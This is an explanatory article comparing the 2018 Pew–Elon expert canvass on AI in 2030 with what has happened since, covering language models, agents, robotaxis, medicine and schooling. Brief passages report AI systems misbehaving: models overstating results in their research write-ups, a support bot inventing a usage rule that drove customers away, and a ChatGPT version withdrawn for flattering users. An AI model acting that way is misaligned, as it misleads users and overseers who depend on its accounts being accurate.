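# The 2018 Pew and Elon University canvass of experts on AI in 2030, compared with events since

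## What were the experts asked in 2018, and what does the 63 percent mean?

In the summer of 2018, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center asked 979 technologists, scholars, executives and activists how artificial intelligence would affect people's lives by 2030. About 63% expected most people to be better off than in 2018, and 37% did not. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018), published that December, contains these percentages and hundreds of the written answers. Events up to December 2026 have borne out some of the forecasts and contradicted others. Many are still undecided because 2030 has not arrived, and some are untestable, meaning too vague for any event to settle.

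### Who answered

The canvass collected answers from invited people who were not a random sample, so its percentages describe only those who replied. According to Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018), Pew and Elon University invited more than 10,000 people to fill in an online form between July 4 and August 6, 2018. Many of the names came from their nine earlier "Future of the Internet" studies and from an older list of people who had made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s. The organizers then added people with a proven interest in AI. Invitees could forward the link, and a few did. The form also covered the 50th anniversary of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. In all, 985 people answered at least one question, and 979 answered the part about AI. That is fewer than one reply for every ten invitations, and the views of the invitees who didn't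 reply are unknown.

After choosing an answer, respondents explained it in their own words. Pew and Elon invited them to describe how people and machines would work together in 2030, with an example from a workplace, a family, a clinic or a classroom. They were also invited to share their hopes and fears, and what anyone could do about them. About half of the respondents stayed anonymous.

Pew did not publish a count of how many respondents were AI researchers. Only 519 respondents filled in the demographic questions, and about 70% of those lived in North America. Asked for their "primary area of internet interest", 33% chose professor or teacher, 17% research scientist, 13% futurist or consultant, and 8% technology developer or administrator, with smaller groups of entrepreneurs, activists, internet pioneers, and politicians or lawyers. None of these categories separates AI from other fields.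 AI specialists did take part, including Ramon Lopez de Mantaras, director of the Spanish National Research Council's AI institute, but so did the chief financial officer of Netflix, a senior editor at The Economist, and many sociologists and media scholars. "Expert" here means roughly someone who thinks about digital technology for a living. Pew warns that the results do not apply to anyone beyond the people who answered.

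### Two questions in one

Respondents first read that analysts expected people to become even more dependent on networked AI. They then had to pick the more likely of two futures. In one, AI would "enhance human capacities and empower them", which the form restated as "most of the time, will most people be better off than they are today?" In the other, AI would "lessen human autonomy and agency" so much that most people would not be better off. (Human agency is people's ability to make and carry out their own decisions.)

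Each option combines a forecast about what AI will do with a forecast about human welfare, though an expert could accept one without the other. Peter Reiner, a neuroethics professor at the University of British Columbia, held a view that none of the options covered. He was "confident that in 2030 both arms of this query will be true," meaning that algorithms would make people more capable and also less autonomous. He treated whether people would be better off as a separate matter, which depended on how much control corporations kept over the way algorithms interact with people. If society failed to watch the industry, he wrote, "we will be functionally rich and decisionally poor."

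The canvass also did not define "better off". Baratunde Thurston, a futurist and former director of digital at The Onion, defined it as a life in which people feel "more valued and happy", and by that definition he expected that most people would not be better off. Erik Brynjolfsson, then director of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, considered poverty, disease and schooling, and thought it more likely than not that AI would make the world a better place. Because they used different criteria, each could conclude in 2030 that his own prediction was right.

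The phrase "most people" was just as open to interpretation. Brian Harvey, a lecturer on the social implications of computer technology at Berkeley, objected to the "we" in the question's preamble because he expected the owners of AI to gain and the workers to lose. In an anonymous answer in Elon University's *Survey X* (2018), a fellow at a university center complained that the question left out who stood to gain or lose, and how those people would feel about 2018 twelve years later. The fellow thought older people would probably remember 2018 and feel worse off, while younger people would have nothing to compare with. The question also combined two predictions, and another respondent accepted only one of them, expecting people to be better off but doubting that AI would be the reason.

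The form did not ask how confident respondents were. A person who was 51% sure and a person who was 99% sure ticked the same box, so the 63% measures how many respondents chose "better off", not how likely they thought that outcome was. This matters most for anyone who fears an unlikely disaster. Katja Grace, then a contributor to the research project AI Impacts, saw "a substantial chance" that AI would leave everyone worse off, perhaps radically so. She put that chance below 50%, but thought the possible loss so large that AI might still be bad for the world in expectation, meaning once each outcome is weighted by its probability. To use invented numbers, a 70% chance of gaining 2 and a 30% chance of losing 10 average out to a loss of 1.6. Given the wording of the question, someone with those beliefs should still choose "better off", because it is the more likely outcome. Greg Shannon, chief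 scientist of the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, did volunteer a ratio, writing that better would appear to outweigh worse by 4 to 1, with a long-term ratio of 2 to 1.

### Reading the result

Another 25 respondents chose neither option. Pew must have left them out of the percentages, since 63% and 37% already add up to 100%. The 63% therefore represents roughly 600 people and the 37% roughly 350.

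The 350 who answered "not better off" did not all expect harm. That answer also covers a world in which little changes. An information science professor and research dean, quoted anonymously by Elon University, chose it after predicting "minimal impact" on most people. The published data do not show how many others reasoned this way, so the share who forecast harm is unknown, but it is at most 37%.

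The press did not always distinguish "not better off" from "worse off". In Fortune, Kelleher (2018), in *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, confused the two and described the mixed group of respondents as "AI experts", though he gave the correct wording two paragraphs later. VentureBeat (2018) got it right in a headline about technologists who don't think AI will improve lives by 2030. The organizers sometimes made the results sound more positive than they were. Elon University's news release, *Elon’s Imagining the Internet Center & Pew Research Center release new study*, opens with the experts' view that AI "will make most people better off" and mentions the 37% only further down. Anderson and colleagues describe the 63% as "hopeful", although the form had asked what was most likely.

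A clear majority of the written answers contained some worry, including many from people who had chosen the optimistic option. Anderson and colleagues grouped the worries under five headings and the proposals under three. The main hopes concerned health care, education and work.

| | Heading | What respondents had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns | Human agency | People lose control of their lives to "black box" tools they don't understand |
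| | Data abuse | Companies pursue profit, and governments power, through surveillance and personal data |
| | Job loss | Automation widens economic divides and brings social upheaval |
| | Dependence lock-in | People who rely on machines lose cognitive, social and survival skills |
| | Mayhem | Autonomous weapons, cybercrime and weaponized lies |
| Remedies | Global good is No. 1 | Cooperation across borders to keep control of complex digital networks |
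| | Values-based system | Policies, with some new regulation and certification, that direct AI to the common good |
| | Prioritize people | Economic and political reform that helps humans "race with the robots" |
| Hopes | Health care | Better diagnosis and treatment, fewer errors, longer healthy lives |
| | Education | Teaching adapted to each learner, with AI assistants |
| | Work | Less drudgery, more efficiency, wider human abilities |

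Anderson and colleagues say that these five concerns came up most often, but they don't say how often. The remedies are less specific than the concerns. In the summary, at least, none comes with a date or an institution to carry it out.

### AI in the summer of 2018

Respondents were writing about a much weaker technology than the one people use in 2026. All AI on the market was narrow, meaning that each system was built for one kind of task, such as recognizing faces in photographs, ranking search results or turning speech into text. Anderson and colleagues gave the voice assistants Siri, Alexa and Cortana as examples, and judged them "not close" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They called these assistants digital "agents", but an AI agent now means a model that uses software tools over many steps to complete a task,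 whereas Siri in 2018 mostly handled one spoken request at a time. Today's agents are built on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text that can then converse, write, program and reason. In 2018, early LLMs existed only as research. OpenAI published its first GPT model that June, a few weeks before the canvass opened, and released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022.

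### Before and after 2018

Pew and Elon had been running such canvasses since 2004, including one in 2014 on robots and jobs, and some of the early ones had 2020 as their target year. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) reviewed eight of those forecasts in *Predicting the Internet*. They found many "on the mark" and others that had missed important influences on the technology. The 56% who doubted in 2007–08 that the internet would make people more tolerant were right, and one of them said that events had turned out worse than she foresaw. Virtual reality spread more slowly than many respondents had expected. Rainie and Anderson had helped to run the original canvasses, so they were partly assessing their own work, but they did not hide the failures.

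Two of the eight bear directly on the 2018 question. In 2011, respondents had to choose between two scenarios for 2020. 51% chose the one in which Western technology firms would have to protect users from repressive governments, and 34% chose the one in which the firms would help such governments censor. Neither scenario came true, as some firms censored for governments, some gave dissidents an outlet, and some did both. In 2009–10, 81% agreed that the internet would enhance human intelligence by 2020. Vogels and colleagues could not say whether this prediction had been right, partly because "intelligence" has no standard definition. "Better off", the term used in the 2018 question, has no standard definition either.

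Later canvasses asked different questions. *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) covers 305 people who responded in the winter after ChatGPT's release. They were asked how the likely development of digital technology in general by 2035 made them feel. Pew Research Center reported that 42% were equally excited and concerned, 37% were more concerned than excited, and 18% were more excited than concerned.

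The Elon center then continued without Pew as the Imagining the Digital Future Center. In autumn 2023 it canvassed 328 experts about AI's effects by 2040 and separately polled a representative sample of 1,021 Americans. Privacy was the top concern in both groups, with 79% of the experts and 66% of the public expecting more harm than good. The experts were more pessimistic than the public about wealth inequality (70% to 37%) but less worried about employment (43% to 55%). They split almost evenly, 48% to 47%, on whether AGI was likely to pose an existential risk to humanity at some point.

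In early 2025, 301 experts responded to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey for *Being Human in 2035*. Asked how AI would change "the essence of being human" over the next decade, 16% expected change mostly for the better, 23% mostly for the worse, and 50% both in fairly equal measure. On individual agency, the worry built into the 2018 question, 44% expected more negative than positive change and 29% expected the reverse. A year later, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) ran a survey on human resilience, with 386 respondents. According to the center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, 82% thought AI would play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years. They split into nearly equal thirds on whether most people would be satisfied with AI's influence over them.

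For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew surveyed 1,013 people who work on AI, all US-based authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, and 5,410 American adults recruited by random sampling. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 76% expected to benefit personally, compared with 24% of the public. Only 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public. But more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and majorities of both worried more about too little regulation than too much.

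Optimistic answers fell from 63% in 2018 to 16% in 2025, but the 2018 form had no middle option, and half the 2025 respondents chose one. If all the 2025 respondents had faced a two-way choice, between 16% and 66% could have answered "better", depending on how that half split. The two results are therefore compatible with no change of opinion or with a large fall in optimism. The questions also had different target years, and the 2018 question was about being better off, while the 2025 question was about the essence of being human.

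Elon's center also changed who it asked, adding more than 1,000 names to its list in the last months of 2024 and another 2,000 in the second half of 2025. A change in who answers can move a result even if nobody changes their mind. In Pew's conference sample, for example, 63% of the male experts but only 36% of the female experts expected a positive impact on the country. With equal numbers of men and women, the same opinions would have produced a headline figure of about 50% instead of 56%.

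## Did the experts foresee what AI would be able to do?

A few respondents described systems much like today's large language models, which arrived years before 2030. Others expected little from AI, and most of their testable forecasts have proved wrong.

### Forecasts that came close to LLMs

Sanjiv Das, a professor of data science and finance at Santa Clara University, came closest to foreseeing what AI would be able to do. He complained that search engines didn't take into account why a person wanted information. He expected "search-thinking bots" that would ask, refine the search, and write up an analysis in whatever tone or political slant the user chose. They would also summarize the articles he had saved on his cloud drive and discuss them with him. He thought a search system that asked such questions would be "clearly available well before 2030". In 2023 Google released NotebookLM,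 which answers questions about documents that the user uploads. In February 2025 OpenAI added a "deep research" mode to ChatGPT, which asks what the user needs, reads web pages for up to half an hour and writes a report with references. Das was right about these features, but he didn't mention the main defect of these systems, which is that they sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. He was also describing only a better search engine, whereas the models behind these products can also write software and prove theorems.

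An anonymous respondent who directed a cognitive research group at a large AI company made two predictions that came true more than four years before 2030. The first was that phones would offer "true natural-language dialog with episodic memory of past interactions". ChatGPT offered such dialogue from November 2022 and came to phones in May 2023, and OpenAI began testing a memory feature in February 2024. Software saves notes or searches old chats, then adds what it finds to the model's input in later conversations. Unlike a person's memory, this does not change the model itself. The second prediction was that apps would become "low-cost digital workers with basic commonsense reasoning". From July 2025, ChatGPT subscribers paying $20 a month could have an agent browse websites, fill in forms and edit spreadsheets for them.

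Greg Lloyd, president of Traction Software, expected "almost every person" to have such an agent by 2030. He also expected new laws to bind the agents, with certificates for each class of activity, much as professional codes bind doctors and lawyers. The agents arrived well before any such certification, and it is not yet clear whether almost everyone will have one by 2030.

Lawrence Roberts, who designed and managed the ARPANET, predicted assistants with "strong context understanding" that people would use by voice or text. They would answer calls, explain websites and find or carry out functions of a program that the user had never tried. LLM chatbots can now give such explanations, and agents can often operate the program too. Roberts also expected the assistants to greatly relieve users' frustration, but they have done this less reliably. In April 2025 the support bot at Cursor, a maker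 of AI coding tools, invented a rule against using the product on more than one device, and some customers canceled.

An unnamed member of the Internet Hall of Fame expected a practical version of Star Trek's "universal translator" for travelers and online discussions. Google's earbuds had offered a clumsy version since 2017. In September 2025 Apple added live translation to its AirPods, which plays the other person's words in the wearer's language a moment later. The forecast has come true for widely spoken languages. But Apple began with five of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, while the device in the series could handle even previously unknown ones.

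Gary Arlen, president of the consultancy Arlen Communications, correctly foresaw legal fights over machine learning's appropriation of intellectual property as AI moved into design, music and art. In January 2023 three artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt over image generators trained on their work without permission. Record companies sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024, and Disney and Universal sued Midjourney a year later. In a case against Anthropic over books, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought copies was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Arlen also suggested that AI might replace conventional lawyers in such litigation, but human lawyers have run all of these cases.

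Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, imagined an AI "Devil's Advocate" that would challenge his decisions with insightful questions. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to do this. Unless asked, though, chatbots tend to agree with the user, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it flattered people.

Among hundreds of written answers, some were bound to look good in hindsight. None of these respondents named the method that would make their forecasts come true. The 120-page report by Anderson and colleagues contains neither "language model" nor "generative", and "text" refers to words that people dictate or type. The closest mention is Das's remark that advances in "language generation" were already well under way. Judith Donath, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, expected programs to compose many of people's messages, but she didn't say how. Charles Zheng, a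 machine-learning researcher at the National Institute of Mental Health, only hoped that AI would get much better at understanding natural language.

It would be harsh to blame the experts for not foreseeing what language models would do, because OpenAI's first GPT paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018), was only weeks old when they were canvassed. Their bigger mistake was that they mostly pictured a separate tool for each job (a translator, a search assistant, a help desk), when a single model now does all three.

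### From GPT-1 to agents

OpenAI trained GPT-1 to predict the next fragment of text in about 7,000 unpublished books. To use it for a particular task, such as answering multiple-choice questions, researchers had to train it again on examples of that task. OpenAI then scaled up the same approach, from 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in GPT-1 to 1.5 billion in GPT-2 in 2019 and 175 billion in GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 marked the break with narrow AI because it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the user's request, without retraining.

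Two further kinds of training turned text predictors into useful assistants. For ChatGPT, people wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI trained the model to produce answers like those ranked highly. From 2024, companies also trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which taught them to reason at length before replying. Developers then made these models into agents by giving them a web browser, a file system and the ability to run code.

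METR, an organization that evaluates AI, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), that length was about two seconds for GPT-2 and about an hour for the best model of early 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

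The number of users grew almost as fast. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude. He says he guided the approach and Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

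The same generation of models did badly at a different kind of research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task. One possible reason for the contrast with mathematics is that a computer can check each step of a proof, while a researcher running experiments has to judge which ideas are worth the money.

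### Forecasts of little change

Daniel Berninger, who led early internet-telephone projects at Verizon, HP and NASA, predicted "another AI Winter arriving well before 2030". An AI winter is a collapse of funding and interest after a period of hype, as in the 1970s and late 1980s. So far the opposite has happened, though a crash in 2027 or 2028 would still fit his words. His reason was that AI "merely 'models' human activity", and that no improvement can turn the model into the thing itself. This philosophical claim is untestable, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valid whether Claude was thinking or only modeling thought.

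Ramon Lopez de Mantaras, the director of the Spanish AI institute, wrote that AI systems would always lack commonsense knowledge and would show "competence without comprehension". In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, programs must work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, if a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" must be the trophy. In 2018 the best programs did only somewhat better than guessing. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% right, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, though they argue that such scores do not prove common sense. If commonsense knowledge means the ability to answer everyday questions like these, events have contradicted Lopez de Mantaras. His claim about comprehension cannot be tested, because any exam a machine passed would count only as evidence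 of competence.

Robert Logan, a physicist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, wrote that computers "will never achieve an equivalency to human intelligence". Because this prediction has no end date, events up to 2030 could disprove it but not confirm it.

An unnamed ARPANET pioneer thought that AI was "far, far away from 'human' levels of performance" and that the next 20 years would not change this. The forecast runs to 2038, but it has already failed. AI systems now write working software and settle famous problems in mathematics, so "far, far away" no longer describes them. A real gap remains between models and human researchers on Epoch AI's test, and whether anyone will build AGI by 2030 is undecided.

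Two other forecasts sound alike, but only the first has proved wrong. Frank Feather, a futurist, wrote that AI would not have "major widespread effects by 2030". More than a billion people now use a technology that barely existed when he wrote. Steve King, a partner at Emergent Research, expected "a modest impact on the lives of most humans". He could still be right, because OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users are about 15% of the world's population, and most people may have felt only a modest impact so far.

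Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at University College London, thought AI would prove "more narrowly applicable than some hope" and would automate a range of small tasks. An anonymous respondent expected Siri and Alexa to be "more helpful but still of only medium utility". Another, quoted by Elon University, saw "less in AI than meets the eye", because even the most advanced systems could do only what people had taught them. All three described the AI of 2018 fairly, but they wrongly assumed that the next 12 years would bring only better versions of the same products.

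A few respondents overestimated, or may have overestimated, what AI would be able to do. Robert Epstein, a psychologist and the founding director of the Loebner Prize for conversational programs, thought AIs would probably have "a type of sentience" by 2030. There is no accepted test for sentience, so nobody can say whether he was right.

Andrew Wyckoff and Karine Perset, of the OECD, advised readers to "avoid current assumptions on the upper limits of future AI capabilities" and made no forecast about human-level AI. Their advice has proved sounder than most of the predictions in the canvass.

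### Driverless taxis

Many of the answers mention self-driving cars, which have taken longer to arrive than expected. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer who had proposed a federal agency to regulate algorithms, thought that by 2030 people would accept that when they hail a taxi, "the taxi will have no driver". Bob Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, wrote that human driving was "on the verge of being over".

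Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began selling rides near Phoenix in December 2018, with a person behind the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public in 2020. Its rival Cruise lost its California permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business a year later.

Most of the growth is recent. Waymo's service reached 14 American cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026) gives the same count and reports that the company plans to expand abroad. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo says little about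 the size of its fleet, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates for individual cities, including more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and only dozens in Denver. The city estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars.

The most reliable figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That is still only one ride a day for every 770 or so Californians, and the cars drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

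Tutt's forecast has more or less come true in San Francisco but not in most of the world, and it has three years left to do so there. Metcalfe was wrong, since people still do nearly all the driving. John Laird, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, expected automated driving to be a reality and to eliminate many deaths. Automated cars are now on the road, but a few thousand of them cannot have made much difference in a country with about 40,000 road deaths a year.

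Barry Hughes, a senior scientist at the University of Denver, hoped that self-driving vehicles would give more freedom to people like his wife, whose sight was failing. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now hail a ride. It quotes the head of a San Diego seniors' foundation saying much the same as Hughes about older riders. This is company publicity, but the benefit is plausible for people who live inside the service area.

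Mark Crowley, a machine-learning specialist at the University of Waterloo, imagined a commuter reading a book on the windshield while the car drove itself along the highway, with about ten seconds' warning to take over when traffic got complicated. In 2022, Mercedes-Benz began selling a system in Germany that gave drivers roughly that much warning, but it worked only in slow highway traffic. It is not yet clear whether the relaxed commute Crowley described will be possible by 2030. His other prediction, that the driver would chat with the car in flawless natural speech, has proved easier to achieve.

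Self-driving cars, which were widely expected, have spread more slowly than LLMs, which few people foresaw. This is partly because LLMs reached people through phones and computers they already owned, while Waymo has to buy cars, map streets and get permission in each place it operates. Errors also matter more in a taxi. A chatbot that gets one answer in 20 wrong is still useful, but few people would ride in a taxi that failed on one trip in 20.

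### Did AI researchers do better?

In her answer to the canvass, Katja Grace said she feared a disaster that she thought unlikely. She had already helped run a survey in 2016 that, unlike the canvass, produced dates that anyone can check. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks.

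| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Translate languages | 2024 | About on time, for widely spoken languages |
| Write a high-school essay | 2026 | ChatGPT could do it in late 2022 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Undecided: a few driverless trucks began commercial runs in Texas in 2025 |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | Undecided |
| Do publishable mathematical research | About 2060 | Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |

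The survey question in the last row was about machines that "routinely and autonomously" prove publishable theorems, including choosing which theorems to prove, but Alpöge guided Claude's work on a problem that people had posed. Even so, the researchers' forecast looks decades too late.

They also gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the date was 2060. In autumn 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it was 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports this last round, which had 2,778 respondents. The specialists' estimate barely changed in six years and then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year, so LLMs seem to have surprised them too.

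The researchers forecast near-term tasks well, and their forecasts were specific enough that their mistakes can be identified. When they were wrong, they had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, as had the doubters in the canvass. Among those canvassed, working on AI did not guarantee foresight. Das taught finance as well as data science, Roberts was a network engineer and Arlen was a media consultant, while Lopez de Mantaras ran an AI institute. But four people are far too few to show that outsiders forecast better, and the anonymous director who foresaw digital workers was an insider.

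## Are health care, education and work better, as the hopeful respondents expected?

The hopeful respondents expected AI to bring benefits mainly in health care, education and work. So far the evidence is strongest in medicine, where researchers have run large randomized trials, and weakest in schools. The mass unemployment that many respondents feared has not happened, though young people seem to be finding it harder to get hired in the occupations most exposed to AI.

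### Health care

John Lazzaro, a retired professor of electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, complained that his doctor spent a fair amount of each appointment typing. He wanted an AI system to listen to the consultation and do the clerical work for her. Such tools, called AI scribes, are now on the market. They record the conversation and draft the visit note, which the doctor then checks.

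*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of two AI scribes with 238 doctors from 14 specialties. For two months from November 2024, a third of the doctors had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third had Nabla, and a third worked as usual. Nabla cut the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about three visits out of ten, so the saving in those visits may have been larger. Surveys also suggested less exhaustion and a lighter workload in both scribe groups, but doctors reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors. The trial was short and covered only one academic medical center, as the researchers caution in UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

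Tan (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, came closer to measuring what had bothered Lazzaro. Observers in Singapore timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians, with and without an AI scribe. With the scribe, the clinicians spent 4.5 minutes per patient on documentation instead of 5.3, and kept eye contact for 77% of the consultation instead of 70%. The total time per patient hardly changed. This was a small study of experienced users, without random assignment.

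Other results are also modest. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reported small time savings and half an extra patient visit per week. A recent meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence that scribes save time as low in certainty. Lazzaro's basic forecast has come true, but the benefit is small. He also imagined a more advanced system that would form a second opinion during the appointment and discreetly pass it to the doctor through a wearable device. It is not yet clear whether that will be normal by 2030.

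James Hendler, a computer science professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, thought that in some countries a patient's first point of contact might be an AI, which would help with early diagnoses and prescriptions. This has already happened informally. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Official versions are rarer, but that same month Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews routine prescriptions, though a human still has to write the original prescription.

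Patients who consult chatbots do not necessarily get good advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not pick the right answer from the chatbot's suggestions. The models dated from 2024 and were much weaker than today's, but a better model doesn't help much if the patient leaves out an important symptom.

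Charles Zheng, the machine-learning researcher, expected a program to label medical images before a radiologist saw them. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) tested something very similar in Sweden's breast screening program, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that in the other group, an AI first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one.

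The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors found before the next round or within two years. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. AusDoc's headline presents this as a 12% cut. But the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, and a difference of 11 cases among more than 100,000 women could be chance. The other results are more impressive. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI group needed 44% less reading by radiologists, and that screening detected 29% more cancers without raising false positives. (The first half of that headline is wrong, since it was screening that found more cancers.)

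It is too early to say whether these women will live longer. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Kate Eddens, a research scientist at Indiana University, raised this problem in the canvass, writing that breast cancer was "over-diagnosed and over-treated". She hoped AI would help each woman decide about screening by calculating her individual risk, but the Swedish system didn't attempt this.

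Kenneth Cukier, a senior editor at The Economist, expected algorithms to diagnose many diseases with doctors "still 'in the loop'", and thought this would bring care to poor and rural people who lacked it. The clearest progress is in tuberculosis screening. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended software that reads chest X-rays as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 and over. The software helps in places that have an X-ray machine but no radiologist.

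The best evidence on language models comes from Nairobi, where OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics, tested a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during visits and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards. OpenAI was evaluating its own technology, and the patients already had a clinic to go to, unlike many of the people Cukier had in mind.

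Conditions in rural clinics can stop a good algorithm from working well. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's trial in Thailand of software that detects diabetic eye disease. The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because nurses were taking them in badly lit rooms. Nurses had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere, even when they could see nothing wrong.

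Cukier was right that such tools would reach poorer countries, but it is not yet clear whether they will improve access much. The WHO and the World Bank estimate that about 4.6 billion people still lacked full access to essential health services in 2023. Valarie Bell, a computational social scientist at the University of North Texas, feared that the rich would see a human doctor and the poor would "get the robot", but the patients in Nairobi received both human and AI care.

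### Education

The respondents who wrote about education mostly hoped for individual instruction. Lou Gross, a mathematical ecologist at the University of Tennessee, expected AI to provide personal instruction that was "currently unavailable or too expensive". Kristin Jenkins, who directed the BioQUEST Curriculum Consortium, said the software would give immediate feedback, set more practice where a student needed it and move on when the student was ready, which would free teachers to spend their time on harder material. Guy Levi, of Israel's Center for Educational Technology, imagined that every learner would have an AI assistant, and that these assistants would communicate with each other to organize teamwork.

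All this is now available, except Levi's negotiating assistants. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons online, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in March 2023. In July 2025, OpenAI added a "study mode" to ChatGPT that asks guiding questions instead of simply giving the answer.

Much less is known about whether students learn more with AI. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford review published that November. Of 1,686 papers on AI in education, only 52, or about 3%, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

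*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, reports one of the more encouraging experiments, a six-week after-school program in Nigeria in which secondary students practiced English with a chatbot while teachers guided them. Students randomly offered a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the final test than the control group, a large effect for a short program. But the control group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours and the teachers.

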